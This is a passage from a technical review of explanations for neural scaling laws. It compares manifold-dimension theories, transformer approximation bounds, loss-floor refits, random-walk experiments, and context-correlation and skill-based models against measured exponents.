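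To test resolution-limited scaling, Bahri et al. used teacher networks with 2 to 9 inputs, whose values were drawn uniformly from a cube, and students with two hidden layers of 192 units. They varied the number of training examples and averaged over eight random seeds. The measured 4/α_D was close to the number of inputs, as predicted by 4/α_D = d. In one four-input case, they also compared the teacher and students along a straight line between two training examples. The networks roughly agreed at both ends, and their agreement in between improved as the training set grew, consistent with the nearest-neighbour argument. Bahri et al. took d to be the number of inputs instead of measuring it, because Sharma and Kaplan's estimates had been close to that number. This is reasonable for teachers with few inputs, though the measured dimension in the earlier experiments was usually somewhat lower.

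The support for 4/d was weaker on image datasets. Bahri and colleagues measured dimensions and data exponents for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, and added results from Wide ResNets. The exponents clearly differed between datasets, but Bahri and colleagues described their relationship with 4/d as "less clear" than in the teacher-student experiments. So the evidence that 4/d predicts data scaling comes almost entirely from synthetic functions.

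The data exponent also depended on architecture. On CIFAR-10, it increased with the width of Wide ResNets up to a saturation width, while changing the depth from 10 to 40 layers had only a mild effect. The narrower networks may have been too small for D to be the only bottleneck.

### Merging the classes

Bahri and colleagues then changed the task and the images separately. Grouping the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into broader categories changed the level of performance but had no visible effect on α_D. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 images strongly affected α_D. They suggest that the network mostly learns the manifold of the images, regardless of the labels.

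This is hard to reconcile with Sharma and Kaplan's definition of the manifold, which includes only the features that matter for the task. A classifier with fewer categories should be able to ignore more of each image, so d should fall and the exponent should rise. But the broader categories were semantic, and recognising a vehicle may take nearly the same features as recognising a bus. In that case the task-dependent manifold would barely change, and the experiment wouldn't distinguish between the two views. Labels based on something much simpler, such as the average colour of the image, would make a better test, especially if d were also measured in the last hidden layer.

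If the images alone determine d, one measurement should work for every task on those images; if the task also matters, each task needs its own. Sharma and Kaplan's results with product teachers are evidence against the simplest version of the idea that the images alone determine d, because the exponent depended on the dimension of the target's largest independent component rather than the total dimension. The abstract of Bahri and colleagues' 2024 journal version no longer states that merging classes leaves the exponents unchanged, and refers more generally to relationships under "modifications of task".

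### Bottlenecks that move

Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, find the distinction useful but insist that the two kinds of scaling are "not different scaling regimes". Both kinds are present at once, because in any situation one resource is the bottleneck and the other isn't. For example, a very large network trained on little data has a resolution-limited exponent for D and a variance-limited one for N. The four cases in the table are therefore two situations, each with two resources to increase.

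Their formulas also show how plentiful a resource must be for the loss to approach its limit as 1/N. In the simplest case, a linear model with unstructured inputs, random features and no noise, having N features instead of infinitely many multiplies the loss by N/(N - D), where D is the number of training examples and N is larger than D. The loss is 1% above its limit when N is 100 times D, 11% above when N is 10 times D, and double the limit when N is twice D. The gap is close to proportional to 1/N only when N is far larger than D.

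With more structured data, random variation between models can slow the improvement from extra examples long before D reaches N. Atanasov and colleagues also found linear models in which the finite-width gap has an exponent other than 1, because the target depends unevenly on the features. The variance-limited exponent is therefore less universal than it is in the simple expansion.

Training time can also be a bottleneck. Bordelon and colleagues followed a linear model throughout training, using its number of features, N, to represent width. Early in training, the loss depends mainly on how many patterns the model has had time to learn, and the gap to the infinite-width loss closes as 1/N. Later, the infinite model continues to improve while the finite one runs out of features, so N becomes the bottleneck and the exponent depends on the task. In their simulations with a = 1.5 and b = 1.25,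 the exponent was 1 early in training and 0.5 at the end.

Real networks trained for a long time on fresh data also had width exponents below 1. Bordelon and colleagues fitted 0.81 for a convolutional network on CIFAR-5M and 0.76 for a transformer on Wikipedia text. These exponents don't contradict the 1/width result, because Bahri and colleagues derived it for a small fixed dataset, and training on fresh data has no data bottleneck. The fully trained limit of the linear model agrees with their formulas.

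A closer replication by Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025), *Beyond Scaling Curves*, raises more doubt. Following the earlier designs, they varied width with 100 training examples, and varied D with eight-unit layers. They found exponents of about 0.5 in both cases and couldn't reproduce the value of 1, which they suspect is due to differences in learning rates and initialisation. They also used Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, and recorded the lowest loss each network reached. Using the lowest loss lets the effective training time vary with N and D, whereas the derivation holds the training procedure fixed.

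Nikolaou and colleagues also examined the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a small training step on one example changes the prediction for another. Widening the network increased the number of directions in which the kernel was effectively active, while giving more data to a tiny network reduced it. The two exponents were similar despite these opposite changes, so matching exponents don't imply the same mechanism.

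In their width experiments, networks began to behave like fixed kernels at about 500 units for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and about 1,000 for CIFAR-10. If those thresholds carry over, training changes the features very little across most of the range from 64 to 11,585 units in the original width experiment. Outside the kernel regime, Bordelon and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-5M improved with computation at a substantially different rate than their linear theory predicted, and that the networks' kernels kept changing throughout training.

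## Does the explanation hold for language models?

Language models are a hard test for the theory, because an exponent as small as 0.076 requires a manifold of about 53 dimensions.

### The dimension of GPT-2's activations

Sharma and Kaplan checked this on the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-2 language models, which has 117 million parameters. GPT-2 is a transformer, a network that uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from earlier tokens. The activations at a single position determine the next prediction on their own only in the final layer, so Sharma and Kaplan recorded the final-layer activations at the last token of 10,000 different texts. They estimated the dimension of these activations to be more than 90.

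This satisfies the inequality α ≥ 4/d, but α is far above 4/d. With d = 90, equality would give an exponent of 0.044, and halving the loss would take nearly six million times as many parameters instead of about 9,000 times as many. The true gap may be larger, since the estimator usually underestimates dimensions this high.

Sharma and Kaplan offer several possible reasons. Networks may exploit special structure in text, as they did with the product manifolds. Or attention and the connections that carry activations past each layer may superimpose several manifolds and inflate the measured dimension. The theory may also be too simple. Their data can't distinguish between these possibilities. The first attention layer had a dimension of 50 to 80, which fits 4/α well, but they didn't count this as support because activations that early may not represent the features that matter for predicting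 the next token.

The choice of texts affected the measured dimension even more than the choice of layer. When Sharma and Kaplan used 1,024 tokens from a single passage, the dimension was only about 7. They conclude that the manifold's structure depends on scale and that a single dimension may not describe it well. The predicted exponent, 4/d, falls from 0.57 at d = 7 to 0.044 at d = 90.

### Rates for transformers

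Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, replaced the informal cell argument with theorems about transformers. They assume that the target function f satisfies

|f(x) - f(y)| ≤ H|x - y|^β, with 0 < β ≤ 1,

where H is a constant and β measures smoothness. Their proof again counts cells, with one constant value per cell, blended where cells overlap. The error in a cell of side s is now of order s^β, so the squared error falls as N^(-2β/d).

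With D training examples, estimating N parameters adds an error of about N/D. The total is smallest, up to a constant factor, when the two errors are equal, which happens at N = D^(d/(2β+d)). The exponents are therefore

α_N = 2β/d and α_D = 2β/(2β + d).

For language, Havrilla and Liao assume β = 1, which gives α_N = 2/d. This is half of Sharma and Kaplan's 4/d because β = 1 limits only how steep the function is. The slope can still change abruptly inside a cell, so fitting a linear function there guarantees no better rate than fitting a constant. An exponent of 4/d requires bounded second derivatives (β = 2), which the theorem doesn't cover.

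To test the data exponent, they trained models with 125 million parameters on web pages (OpenWebText), database code and TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models. They varied dataset size over three orders of magnitude. The measured exponents were between 0.10 and 0.15, and the predictions were within 0.02 of the measured values, though usually too high. TinyStories had the lowest dimension and the largest exponent, as the theory predicts.

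This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the dimension estimate varies. For OpenWebText the estimate was 15.56, which gives a predicted α_D of 0.114. It fell to 12.9 late in long sequences and reached 20 with a much larger model on another corpus. These values give predictions of 0.134 and 0.091, a range nearly as wide as the spread of measured exponents across all three datasets.

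The theory does worse on model size. Havrilla and Liao describe their predictions of α_N as close but too low, yet for GPT-2 the predicted value is 2/15.56 = 0.129, well above the observed 0.076. Lowering β from 1 to 0.59 would match the observed value, but unless β were measured separately, this would be fitting the exponent rather than predicting it.

The two formulas can also be tested without knowing β or d. Combining them gives α_D = α_N/(1 + α_N), so the data exponent should always be smaller than the parameter exponent. For GPT-2, Havrilla and Liao list a larger data exponent, with α_D = 0.095 and α_N = 0.076, so no choice of β and d can produce both values.

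Havrilla and Liao's estimated dimension of about 16 is also far below the 90 that Sharma and Kaplan found for a similar model. Havrilla and Liao used a maximum-likelihood estimator with 20 neighbours and took 32 tokens from each document. Sharma and Kaplan had already found that a maximum-likelihood estimator gave lower values in GPT-2's later layers, and that tokens from the same passage gave much lower values.

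*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) extends the theorems to models that send each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The exponents are the same, but N counts only the parameters active for a given token. The choice of experts adds an error that shrinks as 1/D. This version allows any positive β, so β = 2 recovers 4/d. Zoubeirou a Mayaki presents the bounds as a conservative baseline, not as tight predictions. Havrilla and Liao's theorems call for the same caution because they bound the squared error of the best possible fit, while language models minimise cross-entropy by gradient descent.

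### Which exponent needs explaining?

The exponent of 0.076 comes from a fit to the total loss. But the derivation of 4/d for cross-entropy applies only to the loss above the entropy of the data, so a proper test has to subtract that entropy first.

Hoffmann and colleagues included such a floor in their 2022 Chinchilla study. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted those data and found a floor of 1.82 and α_N = 0.347, which makes 4/α about 11.5 instead of 53. For six Pythia models, all trained on 300 billion tokens, they found that leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the mean squared error of the fit almost ten times as large.

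The refitted curve for unlimited data, L = 1.82 + 478N^(-0.347), shows how a loss floor, here 1.82, can make the exponent appear small. The table gives the slope of the total loss, including the floor, on logarithmic axes.

| Parameters | Total loss | Slope | 4/slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.61 | 0.106 | 38 |
| 1 billion | 2.17 | 0.057 | 70 |
| 10 billion | 1.98 | 0.028 | 142 |

The dimension inferred from these slopes would rise from 38 to 142 as the network grows, even though the text and the underlying exponent stay the same.

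In *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) accept that there may be a floor but defend the small exponent. They argue that the floor dominates the loss of large models, so the effective exponent of 0.05 to 0.1 determines how many more resources further improvement takes. At an exponent of 0.1, halving the loss takes 1,024 times the resources, which they consider unsustainable. They cite 4/d to explain the exponent's small value.

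Their argument assumes that the total loss is the right measure of progress and that 4/d describes its slope. The first assumption is debatable, since no amount of resources could halve a loss of 2.17 if 1.82 of it is irreducible. The second conflicts with Sharma and Kaplan's derivation. If the irreducible loss flattens the curve, the manifold's dimension doesn't explain the flattening. The effective exponent of the total loss also falls towards zero as N grows, while the theory predicts a constant.

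Barkeshli and colleagues assume that a fit can identify the loss floor. Nobody can directly measure that floor, the entropy of natural text, and a higher estimate of it generally gives a larger exponent. They acknowledge that the fitted values depend on the range of sizes included. The exponent also varied with the training method. Two-layer transformers had a mean α_N of 0.35 under standard settings and 0.50 under a scheme that adjusts initial weights and learning rates to the width, although context length and batch size also differed. There is some evidence for the small exponent too. The original straight line covered at least five orders of magnitude in N, and a substantial floor should have bent it.

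Still, the manifold theory is about the exponent above the floor, and the GPT-2 result fits that exponent less well. A dimension of 90 is 1.7 times 4/α if α is 0.076, but nearly eight times 4/α if α is 0.347. The inequality holds in both cases, but in the second it is too loose to be much use for prediction. Havrilla and Liao's dimension of about 16 comes closer, since 4/16 is 0.25, compared with 0.347. But this comparison takes the dimension from one corpus and the exponent from another, and uses a different smoothness from the one they assumed.

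### Tokens without a manifold

Tokens are discrete, so one token can't shift gradually into another the way a pixel can become slightly brighter. To study scaling in a simple discrete setting, Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random walks. They made a graph of 8,192 nodes with about 53,000 randomly placed links and treated each node as a token. At every step, the walk moved to a neighbour of the current node, chosen uniformly at random. Predicting the next token therefore means learning a large table of transition probabilities.

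The loss above the floor followed approximate power laws, with mean exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data, even though neither the graph nor the walks contained a power law. Power laws fitted better than exponentials, with a mean squared error about 7 times smaller for parameters and 24 times smaller for data. Because the tokens have no obvious manifold, Barkeshli and colleagues conclude that the manifold explanation "appears to be inapplicable".

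Sharma and Kaplan place the manifold in the network's activations rather than in the raw input, so their explanation may still apply to text. A transformer turns each token into a list of real numbers, and these lists could lie on a smooth surface even though the tokens are discrete.

This reply doesn't help much for the random walks. Only the current node affects the next step, so the features needed for prediction take just 8,192 distinct values, one for each node. Like the numbers in modular addition, these values are a finite set of points, not a sample from a continuous surface. The cell argument also needs nearby points to have similar values, but a random graph has no natural notion of nearby nodes with similar outputs. Each node has about 13 neighbours, and two randomly chosen nodes share an average of only 0.02 neighbours, so learning one node's transitions reveals little about most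 others.

The reply is more plausible for language. Many words have similar uses, and there are so many possible contexts that the activations they produce might fill a nearly continuous region. The random walks show that a power law alone isn't evidence for a manifold, but language models could still have one.

Barkeshli and colleagues also trained transformers on increasingly realistic text. The simplest version preserved only how often one token follows another. Small transformers generated the intermediate versions, and the most realistic was natural language.

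| Training text | α_N | α_D |
|---|---|---|
| Token pairs only | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| From a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| From a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Natural language | 0.50 | 0.41 |

On the manifold account, the dimension estimated as 4/α_N doubles from about 4 to 8. Bahri and colleagues predict about 4/d for both exponents, so the data exponent should also halve, but it fell by only a quarter. A single dimension therefore doesn't explain both columns, unless something other than resolution limits the loss in some of these experiments. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest studying the internal activations but didn't do so. Measuring d in these networks would test Sharma and Kaplan's reply directly.

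### Predicting the exponent from the text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the data exponent without using a manifold. In their account, a larger dataset mainly helps a model use words further back in the text.

Their derivation starts with the correlation between tokens that are n positions apart. For each pair of tokens, they compare how often the two occur at that distance with how often they would if they were independent. The strongest correlation falls roughly as n^(-β), where β is now the rate of decay and not smoothness. A dataset of D tokens estimates these frequencies with random errors of order D^(-1/2). The model can detect the correlation only if it exceeds the error, so the longest useful distance is

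n* ∝ D^(1/(2β)).

The second ingredient is how much a longer context helps. Let Hₙ be the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the next token that remains when one knows the previous n. It approaches its limit H∞ as n^(-γ). If the model quickly learns to use everything within the distance n*, the remaining loss comes mostly from the context it can't yet use. Substituting n* for n gives

L - H∞ ∝ D^(-γ/(2β)), so α_D = γ/(2β).

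Cagnetta and colleagues measured both quantities on TinyStories and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Dataset | γ | β | Predicted α_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, ten times as much data should make the useful context about 3.7 times longer and reduce the loss above the floor by about 35%. Exponents fitted to the losses of trained transformers overlapped the predicted ranges over most of the data sizes tested.

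The theory also predicts that the loss curves for different context lengths n will coincide when D is divided by n^(2β) and the loss is multiplied by n^γ, and they nearly did. This is stronger evidence than the match of a single exponent, because it tests the proposed mechanism at many context lengths. The manifold theory makes no comparable prediction. A further check on TinyStories found that the loss at each context length up to 12 tokens approached its limit faster than the overall loss fell, as the derivation assumes.

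Cagnetta and colleagues couldn't get Hₙ for long contexts by counting, so they estimated γ from the losses of trained models. Several architectures gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. On WikiText the correlations followed two power laws, and the researchers used the one for distances up to about 32 tokens. The useful context in their experiments was only a few tens of tokens long, while current models handle more than 100,000. The rescaled curves also have no separate term for H∞, so the dispute over the floor affects this theory too. The theory predicts only the data exponent and doesn't explain α_N.

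Cagnetta and colleagues state that "no existing theory" could quantitatively predict the exponents of modern language models trained on natural language. Taken literally, this overlooks the predictions Havrilla and Liao published two years earlier. But those predictions required assuming a value for the smoothness and treating an upper bound as an estimate. Cagnetta and colleagues have no free parameter of that kind, though they assume fast learning within the useful context.

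The two groups disagree on the exponent for TinyStories. Havrilla and Liao measured less than 0.15, while Cagnetta and colleagues measured losses consistent with 0.185. Havrilla and Liao trained models with a fixed context length of 1,024 tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues took the best loss across several context lengths at each dataset size and fitted only the early part of the curve. Each theory matches its own group's measurements, so a fair comparison would apply both to the same trained models.

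### Skills and clusters

The quantization model, proposed by Eric Michaud and colleagues, explains power laws by assuming that a network learns discrete skills, starting with those that are useful most often. If the k-th skill reduces the loss by an amount proportional to k^(-(α+1)), the loss left after the first n skills is proportional to n^(-α). The sum is the same as for kernel spectra, with skills in place of eigenfunctions. If every skill needs about the same number of parameters, the loss of a network with N parameters falls as N^(-α), whatever the dimension of the data.

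*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) derives both pictures from percolation theory, which studies how random connections form clusters. In Brill's model, possible data points form a grid, and two neighbouring points belong to the same cluster if the same function works for both. When there are many connections, one giant cluster dominates and the network has to approximate a single function on it, as in Sharma and Kaplan's theory. At the critical density where a giant cluster first appears, cluster sizes follow a power law. Each cluster then acts as a separate skill, and larger clusters matter more often.

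For high-dimensional data at the critical density, percolation theory gives a skill exponent α of 1 and a cluster dimension of 4. A network with linear pieces would therefore learn within a cluster at the rate 4/4 = 1, which is the boundary between the two pictures. Brill predicts a data exponent of 1/2, near some of the values Barkeshli and colleagues measured on text. The prediction for model size is harder to compare with language models because it is stated in terms of independent degrees of freedom, and Brill leaves open how these relate to parameters. The experiments used small artificial datasets from the percolation model, so they don't show which side of the threshold natural language is on.
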